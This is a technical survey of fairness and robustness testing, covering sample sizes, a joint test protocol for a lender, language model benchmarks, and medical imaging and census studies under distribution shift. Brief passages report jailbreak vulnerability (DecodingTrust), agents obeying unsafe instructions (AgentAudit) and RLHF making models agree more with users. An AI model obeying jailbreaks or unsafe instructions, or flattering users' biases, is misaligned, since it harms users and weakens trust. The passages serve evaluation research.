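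Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how lopsided a group's results must be before they count as evidence of a disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, the results for a group of ten count as evidence only if at least nine members are refused. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, a group with fewer than 35 members can't provide such evidence, even if every member is refused.

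For small groups, they replace the usual interval with a Bayesian one, which combines the data with a prior assumption. Under their default prior, a rate of 5 in 7 has an interval from 35% to 91%, which is narrower than the exact interval but still too wide to be useful. The lender can collect more data on such a group or report that its test was inconclusive.

### A joint test protocol

One way to address these problems is to apply every measure to the same people under four conditions: clean and attacked data from the home region, and clean and attacked data from the new region.

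1. Before testing, choose the groups and measures, the limit ε for each feature, and τ with its unit.
2. Draw a sample from each region, with enough people in each group according to the formula. As in tests across hospitals, the second sample should come from a real second place.
3. Attack a copy of every record in both samples. Run the attack afresh on each model, because a change that misleads one model may not mislead another. Include an attack that tries to widen the gap between groups as well as one that causes errors.
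4. Under each condition, compute every group's approval rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and explanation faithfulness.
5. Report each rate with its interval and the number of people behind it, and then the gap with its own interval.
6. Repeat the test on a standard model, and on versions of the model with one safeguard left out.

The following invented results give the share of defaulters that a lender's model correctly refuses. The home sample has 400 defaulters from each group, and the new region's sample has 150 from A and 60 from B. Brackets give 95% intervals.

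| Condition | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, clean | 80% (76–84) | 80% (76–84) | 0 |
| Home, attacked | 70% (65–74) | 66% (61–70) | 4 |
| New region, clean | 78% (71–84) | 75% (63–84) | 3 |
| New region, attacked | 64% (56–71) | 45% (33–58) | 19 |

A lender that tested for attacks only in its home region, and for population shift only without attacks, would see gaps of at most 4 points between the groups, but the gap is 19 points when both occur together. Because the same people appear in the clean and attacked samples, the lender can also count flipped decisions. In the new region, the attack turned 21 of 117 correct refusals (18%) into approvals in group A, and 18 of 45 (40%) in group B. The lender can use the absolute rates to detect levelling down, such as a model that refuses only 45% of defaulters in both groups.

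*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends giving intervals for each group separately instead of differences or ratios. But the gap needs an interval too. In the last row, the interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A reader who saw only the two groups' intervals, which overlap slightly, could think the difference was due to chance.

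Some measures, such as faithfulness, have no simple formula for a confidence interval. For these, the lender can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the test records at random with replacement and recomputes the measure each time. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of early warning systems controlled by vendors, used 5,000 such samples for each of 216 group figures. Even if 95% intervals are accurate, about 11 out of 216 will miss the true value. The lender should therefore decide in advance which few figures determine whether the model passes.

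These bootstrap intervals reflect variation from the choice of test people but not from retraining, so they are right for judging a finished model. To judge a training method, the lender must also retrain several times, as Singh and colleagues did. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, a 2023 study of predicted occupations, found that gaps between men and women were particularly unstable in samples of 10,000 or 20,000 people. In the smaller samples, the models predicted "surgeon" for only 41 people in the test set.

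The protocol gives only the worst results that the lender's attacks and samples happened to produce. An extra row could hold a certified worst-case gap, like that of Ehyaei and colleagues.

### Altering the input of a language model

A lender might also use a language model, which generates text in response to a prompt, to read applicants' letters or answer their questions. Such a model can do many tasks, so testers have to choose which tasks to test as well as which properties to measure.

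In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 42 sets of tasks. For 16 core sets, they aimed to measure seven properties: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 combinations of task set and property.

HELM tests robustness and fairness in nearly the same way. To test robustness, it makes small changes to the text, such as adding typing errors. To test fairness, it rewrites the text from Standard American English into African American English, or replaces words that indicate race or gender. For both, HELM takes the model's worst score on each question across the altered versions, then averages these scores. This kind of fairness is close to individual fairness, because the model should answer equivalent questions equally well.

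HELM's two robustness tests don't match the definitions of robustness used for other models. HELM leaves out adversarial attacks because they take too many queries, and it leaves out distribution shift because testers would need to know what data the models were trained on.

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models. Part of this correlation probably comes from how robustness is measured, because a model that fails the original question is unlikely to answer every altered version correctly. The correlation still had large exceptions. For example, the model TNLG v2 scored 72.6% on questions about stories but only 38.9% when the text contained small errors.

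Rewriting text also misses real differences between groups, since people who speak different dialects may write about different things. Where possible, Liang and colleagues therefore compared performance on text from different groups. A model called OPT needed 1.51 bits per byte to encode tweets in White English and 2.11 for tweets in African American English, about 40% more, which means it predicted the African American English tweets less well.

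Later benchmarks measured more properties. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including fairness, adversarial robustness and performance on unfamiliar kinds of text. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. This may be because GPT-4 followed misleading instructions more precisely.

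TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, set out principles for eight properties and measured six of them in 16 models, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024). It did not measure the other two, transparency and accountability. In its tests, more capable models tended to be more trustworthy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) kept the same six properties.

### Preference training improves some scores and worsens others

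Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters before and after this training. They first trained each model to imitate preferred answers, then trained it on the comparisons with one of two standard algorithms. The table gives the average change relative to the original score.

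| Property | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 wrong actions that the model fails to call wrong | 31% lower (better) |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 biased statements that the model agrees with | 150% higher (worse) |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions about common errors | 25% lower (worse) |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals private details from the conversation | 12% higher (worse) |
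| Toxicity | Highest toxicity among five continuations of a prompt | Almost none |

A tendency to answer "yes" could explain both the improvement in ethics and the increase in stereotypes. In the ethics test, the model has to say whether each action is immoral, and all of them are, so only "no" counts as a mistake. In the stereotype test, "yes" counts as bias. A model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect ethics score and the worst possible bias score, even if it had no moral views or prejudices.

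Li and colleagues suggest that the bias result arose because RLHF made the models more likely to agree with users. Also testing the models on harmless actions and on statements that contradict the stereotypes would distinguish a tendency to agree from prejudice. The tests did not cover robustness, and the models are small by today's standards.

### How recent models compare

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 language models on nine properties, using 46 tests. The table shows some of the results, scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better. A high score in the last column means that a model seldom refuses harmless requests. The proprietary models are versions from late 2025 or earlier, and the entries the paper lists as GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 are the smaller versions named in the table.

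| Model | Adversarial robustness | Unfamiliar text | Fairness | Resistance to jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6 | 89.5 | 68.8 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 91.6 | 76.7 | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 | 89.1 | 79.0 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 | 88.1 | 62.7 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 69.8 | 86.5 | 71.2 | 99.5 | 79.6 |

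As with the older classifiers, no model did best on everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 resisted almost all jailbreaks, but small changes to ordinary text misled them more often than they misled Gemini 3 Flash. A lender should therefore not treat resistance to jailbreaks as evidence of general adversarial robustness.

Across all the models, scores for adversarial robustness and for unfamiliar text were strongly correlated, at 0.75. Resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with answering harmless requests. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, fairness had a correlation of about 0.5 with adversarial robustness, but this dropped to about zero when three Google models were excluded. Correlations across models also cannot show how a single model would change if its developer trained it to be fairer.

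The fairness score averages four quite different tests, covering stereotypes, gendered language, ideological preferences and predicted incomes. The income test's score is 1 minus Cramér's V, which measures how strongly predictions depend on group. The lender in the Dr. FERMI example, where V was 0.23, would score 77, which doesn't show either approval rate. The income test also has only 810 records, about a third of what the lender in the earlier example needs to detect a 5-point gap.

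Extreme scores need checking. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 2.6 for adversarial robustness, compared with 56.9 for the original. Deniz and colleagues argue that this training made the new model's decisions brittle. But most of the tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. The new model also scored only 10 on the unfamiliar text, which nobody had altered to mislead it.

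It may often have failed to give a usable answer because the tests limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, and reasoning models often write at length before they answer. A Qwen 3 model trained in a similar way scored 65.6. For a test like this, a lender should count missing answers separately from wrong ones.

#### Why one overall score is not enough

Deniz and colleagues reranked the top 15 models with different weights for different uses. GPT-4o came first with weights suited to research and fourteenth with those suited to writing code. A lender that cared only about fairness, adversarial robustness and performance on unfamiliar text, all equally, would rank Claude Haiku 4.5 eighteenth of the top 20, although it is joint third in the overall ranking.

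An overall score can also hide how a model fails. *AgentAudit* (2026) tested language models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged a trust score of 95.1 over nine tasks, and GPT-5 averaged 80.6. Three other models scored below 60, each for a different reason. Sarvam 105B most often obeyed unsafe instructions, Llama 3.3 70B often failed to finish the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made mistakes with its tools. These failures need different remedies. Nine tasks are also too few to expose rare failures.

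None of aiXamine's nine properties covers whether explanations are faithful. It also tests each property with different questions, so its results do not show whether a model stays fair under attack or in unfamiliar dialects. Developers' own reports do little to fill these gaps. Almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, describes their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks as sparse. It also found no standardised data for tracking fairness or explainability over time.

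A lender that uses a language model can apply the joint protocol to real letters from both regions. It could also rewrite letters in another dialect, as HELM does, to see whether the model answers the same request differently.

Any later change to the model makes these results out of date. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) measured Gemma 1.1 7B before and after pruning, this time to make the model cheaper to run. The original model scored 68.9% for robustness and 44.7% for fairness. Two pruning methods that each removed four of every eight parameters left robustness at 65.2% and 63.6%, but one lowered fairness to 32.7% while the other raised it to 54.5%. Providers may also update online models without notice, so the lender should record the exact version and test date, and repeat the tests regularly.

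## Testing on places and populations the model has not seen

Researchers often test a new training method on a shift simulated to match the method's assumptions, but a lender cannot choose how a new region will differ from its current one. Several teams have therefore tested fair and robust training on data from a second real location, such as another hospital, ward or state. Models that were fair in the first location were often less fair in the second, and well-tuned standard models were hard to outperform.

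### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

A network trained to find disease in chest X-rays can also detect signs of a patient's age, sex and race and, as in the earlier lung disease example, treat them as evidence of disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this a demographic shortcut, a spurious feature that reveals a protected attribute.

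They trained networks on the Boston images in the table and tested them on the other five collections.

| Collection | Place | Images | No finding | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – |
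| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 22.6% |

Yang and colleagues trained each network to detect one of an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no finding. They compared standard training with five other methods, and looked at fairness by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. They trained every combination of finding, method and grouping with 12 settings and three runs per setting, for a total of 3,456 networks. They measured fairness by the errors most likely to delay treatment, which are missing a disease and declaring a sick patient healthy.

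To measure how much a network had learned about a group, they froze its internal features and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from them. Networks whose features revealed more about the group tended to be less fair, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases they report in detail. These correlations don't prove that the networks used the shortcut, because a network can hold information without using it.

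In Boston, standard networks for detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the miss rates for patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Two fair training methods, GroupDRO and DANN, closed this gap while ranking patients about as well overall as the standard networks did. GroupDRO trains for the group with the highest loss, and DANN applies adversarial debiasing to the internal features. In the "no finding" task, however, fairer networks tended to have larger calibration differences between groups.

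Networks that ranked patients well in Boston also did so elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was an unreliable guide to fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between fairness in the two settings was negative in five, positive but below 0.5 in three, and at least 0.5 in the other eight. It was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs, with fairness compared across age groups. For detecting collapsed lungs, with fairness compared across groups defined by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A hospital cannot know in advance whether fairness on its own patients will predict fairness elsewhere.

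A gap in a new place depends on the gap at home and on how much each group's error rate changes:

new gap = home gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

For example, a network trained at Stanford classified sick men and sick women as healthy at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Further fairness training at Stanford could hardly have reduced the gap there, so the hospital would have had to find out why the move affected women more.

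#### Choosing a network before the move

Yang and colleagues also asked which network a hospital should choose if it has no data from the new place. They kept only networks that ranked patients nearly as well as the best standard one, then compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute. On average, choosing the network whose features revealed least about a patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups in the new places than choosing the network with the smallest gap in the original place. Among the training methods, DANN did best.

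The published p-values overstate this evidence. The comparison between the two rules has a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, but a rank-sum test on two sets of 42 values cannot give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵, even if the sets do not overlap. The researchers presumably applied the test to their 1,000 bootstrap averages, in which case more resampling would have lowered the p-value further. The 42 combinations also share patients and networks, so they are not independent tests.

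Removing information about a group can also do harm. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should take sex into account because it directly affects the risk.

### Fair training against standard training

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models to compare standard training with ten other methods on ten medical image datasets. The datasets ranged from 110 to 370,955 images and included X-rays, skin photographs, eye scans and brain scans. For two pairs of datasets, they trained models on one and tested them on the other. One pair was the Stanford and Boston X-rays, and the other was brain scans from scanners of two different strengths.

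The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. No method was significantly better than standard training on overall AUC, AUC for the worst group or the gap between groups, in either the original setting or the new one. Some methods that ranked above standard training in the original setting ranked below it in the new one.

However, the significance test could easily have missed a modest but real improvement. By its usual formula, with 11 methods and 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, a method has to rank about 3.4 places higher than standard training on average for the difference to be significant. The tests in new settings had at most ten combinations, which raises the requirement to about 4.8 places. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many training steps and does not use group labels, ranked first for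 overall and worst-group AUC in both kinds of test, so it is a reasonable method to try.

These results need not conflict with the success of fair training in Boston, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a network ranks patients equally well in two age groups but gives younger patients lower scores. With a single cut-off, it will miss more of the younger patients who are sick. A method that raises younger patients' scores can close this gap without changing the AUC in either group.

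How the researchers chose among trained models mattered more than the training method. One rule was to discard any model if another did better for at least one group and no worse for the others, then pick the remaining model with the highest worst-group AUC. With standard training, this rule gave a significantly better worst-group AUC than choosing by overall performance, and overall AUC was not significantly worse. A lender can apply this rule to models it has already trained if its test data record each person's group.

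Most of these networks are small by today's standards. *FairMedFM* (2024) extends this kind of test to 20 foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. It describes research on their fairness in medical imaging as still at an early stage.

### Several shifts at once

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) investigated why fairness fails to carry over to new settings. Their first model identified skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states, then tested it on 1,924 cases from the same service and 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05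 percentage points in the US data and 12.86 points in Colombia.

Their second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on data from general intensive care units, which treated 17,641 patients, and tested it on 10,442 patients in two heart units at the same Boston hospital. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the heart units.

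Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap in those units fell from 7 points to 0.8. But the adjustment made the model less fair to patients in the heart units, where the accuracy gap grew to 11.4 points and the equalised odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

To find out what had shifted, the researchers tested one variable at a time.

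1. Draw a graph of what causes what. For the skin model, age and sex affect the condition, and all three affect the photograph.
2. Choose a variable, such as the condition, and list its direct causes.
3. Reweight the cases from both places so that these causes have the same distribution in each.
4. Test whether the variable still differs on average. If it does, something about the place affects it directly.

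Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients under 50 and 30% of older patients in both countries. If a quarter of the patients are over 50 at home and half are over 50 abroad, the condition affects 15% of patients at home and 20% abroad. Reweighting by age removes the difference, so only the age mix differs between the countries. If a difference remained, doctors abroad might be seeing more of the condition or diagnosing it differently.

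In the skin data, patients in Colombia were older, three of the 27 categories of condition differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex, and photographs of the same conditions also differed. In the intensive care data, patient groups, existing illnesses and treatments all differed. The reason for admission, which the model did not receive, probably caused most of the differences in intensive care.

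This is a serious problem for training methods that allow only one kind of shift. In intensive care, choosing only features with a stable relation to the label would have left no observed features to use. The tests depend on the assumed graph and can miss a real difference when the sample is small, so they are better at finding problems than at showing that a variable is stable.

Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where people will use the model. For a lender, even a few hundred applications would show whether group proportions and features differ. Training on data from several places may also help. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at outside sites. It also found that training on data from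 several centres improved results, but it concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether such training preserves fairness.

### US states and years

Much of the evidence on tabular data in earlier sections comes from the Adult dataset. Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced it to a 1994 US census survey in *Retiring Adult* (2021) and found that its income threshold of $50,000 is unusually high. At the time, 76% of all people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women had incomes below it. A model that predicted an income below $50,000 for everyone would therefore be more accurate for Black people and women than for the population as a whole.

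The income threshold also affects how much accuracy a model appears to lose when it is made fairer. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and tested three fairness methods at different thresholds. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000, which is close to the median income, than near $50,000. Results on Adult may therefore understate the accuracy lost in a more typical task.

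As a replacement, they created five prediction tasks from a larger census survey: income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time and moving house. Each task has a separate dataset for every US state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. The income task covers about 1.66 million people in 2018 alone.

When a model trained in one state was tested in another, its accuracy and fairness changed unpredictably, sometimes improving and sometimes getting worse. The effect of the same fairness method also varied greatly between states. Over time, however, fairness was more stable than accuracy, with or without a fairness method. The lender's fairness test from last year is therefore better evidence about this year's applicants in its home region than about applicants in another region.

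More data did not necessarily reduce the gaps. Results also differed significantly between one national model and separate models for each state. A lender with two regions faces the same choice and should compare a shared model with separate ones before deciding where to apply a fairness constraint.

### Tree ensembles as the model to beat

Many studies of robust training on tabular data compare only neural networks. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) also tested two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and gradient boosting. They trained more than 340,000 versions of 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, which ranged from 1,000 credit records to 499,350 income records. In each dataset, they measured accuracy for four groups, such as those formed by combining sex and race.

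The tree ensembles matched or beat the robust and fair methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between groups, although they were trained only for average performance. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, was significantly more accurate than networks trained with distributionally robust optimisation, both overall and for the worst group.

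Trees also took much less time to tune. On the largest dataset, Gardner and colleagues tried about 12,000 XGBoost settings in one day on a CPU, or about 7 seconds each. Trying 3,250 settings for one robust method took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each.

Robust training may still be useful despite the study's results. The study's robust methods all used neural networks, so trees may have done better because of the type of model and not how it was trained. The main comparison also used accuracy, but many fairness methods aim for equal approval rates or equal error rates, which they can achieve without raising worst-group accuracy.

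The study also did not test new places, since each model's test data came from the same population as its training data. In Singh and colleagues' tests on new populations, gradient boosting had mixed results. A lender should still include a well-tuned tree ensemble as a baseline, because there is little reason to use a more complicated fair network that cannot beat it in the new region.

### Faces in four visual styles

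In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test for large visual shifts from 100,000 faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image for sex, race, age and other features. To test models on new styles, the researchers trained on three styles, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over all four choices of test style.

They did not measure how much any one model's fairness declined, because they used different fairness methods for the ordinary test and the new styles. The table shows the range of parity gaps between men and women across methods when the task was to identify elderly people.

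| Test | Fairness methods | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, all styles mixed | Five | 74.5–79.3% | 7–9 |
| New style | Six | 74.6–82.3% | 12–15 |

The gaps were larger in the new styles, but part of the increase may be due to the different methods. The link between sex and age also differs between styles, which would change the parity gap even for a model that made no mistakes.

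The comparison with standard training is also incomplete because Lin and colleagues do not report a fairness gap for it, so we can't tell whether the fairness methods made the predictions fairer. In new styles, the model given standard training classified age with 88.0% accuracy, higher than with any of the six fairness methods. But its F1 score, which falls when a model misses elderly people or wrongly labels others as elderly, was 26 out of 100. It probably achieved its high accuracy by labelling nearly everyone as not elderly.

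Methods designed only to keep accuracy in new styles had mixed results. When the task was to identify sex, standard training was 79.0% accurate, while three robust methods scored between 46% and 56%, close to guessing. MBDG reached 85.3%. It uses a generative model to create training images in varied styles, which prepares the network for the kind of change in this test. A lender has no equally obvious way to generate realistic data on applicants from a region it does not know.

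### Monitoring after deployment

Fairness where a model was developed gives little assurance of fairness elsewhere, so some testing has to continue while the model is in use. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the chest X-ray study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a model's fairness where it is used may be more valuable than a developer's guarantee. They recommend continuously monitoring overall performance, performance by group, and patient outcomes.

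Schrouff and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the model makes predictions but nobody acts on them. A lender could let its clerks decide on the first applications from the new region and record what the model would have decided. The lender could then retrain or adjust the model before relying on it.

Once the model is in use, the lender can monitor some figures immediately, but others have to wait for repayments.

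| Figure, for each group | When the lender has it | What a change may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants and their features | At once | Demographic or covariate shift |
| Approval rate | At once | A new demographic parity gap |
| Number of applicants just below the cut-off | At once | More applicants whom a small false statement could get approved |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | After months or years | Label or concept shift |
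| True positive rate | Only with repayment data for some applicants the model would refuse | A new equal opportunity gap |

To estimate the last figure, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and see who repays. The lender will lose some money this way, but it will also get retraining data on people the model would otherwise have excluded.

The lender should record each group's rate as well as the gap. Comparing each rate with its value in the original location shows which group the move has affected more.

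Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the lender tests one gap every month at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year. Testing at the 0.4% level reduces this to about 5%, but the lender will take longer to notice a real change. It should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, such as by sending borderline cases to a clerk while it investigates.

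### When group labels are missing

All of these checks require knowing each person's group, which organisations often do not record. Of the six X-ray collections, only those from Boston and Stanford include race. Yang and colleagues could therefore test whether racial fairness carried over from Boston to Stanford, but not to Bethesda, Alicante or Hanoi.

The most direct solution is to ask a sample of applicants which group they belong to, where the law allows it. The lender can estimate a gap without knowing every applicant's group, but it needs enough people from each group, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Gardner and colleagues point out that self-reports are more dependable than a stranger's guess from a photograph.

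A lender could also guess each applicant's group from other information, but wrong guesses usually hide part of the gap. Suppose two groups are the same size, the guesses are right 80% of the time for each, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions. Each guessed group then contains 20% of people from the other group, so a true gap of 15 points will appear as 9. If the mistakes are related to the decisions, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

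Training a model to reduce loss for the people with the highest losses does not require group labels, but it does not replace checking results by group. Gardner and colleagues found that choosing a robust network by its average loss on the hardest cases could significantly lower worst-group accuracy. The hardest cases may be spread across all groups or may be mislabeled.

Testers can also use people's features to find groups that a model serves poorly. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) does this for clinical risk models. It uses a decision tree to divide patients into subgroups in which predicted risks differ from actual outcomes, then checks on separate data whether the differences persist. Because differences can arise by chance in very small subgroups, it recommends repeating the analysis without those subgroups.

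A lender might find in this way that its model underestimates how often seasonal workers with short tenancies repay. It could correct that error without knowing anyone's ethnicity, but it would have to ask some of those workers their ethnicity to learn whether the error falls mainly on one group.
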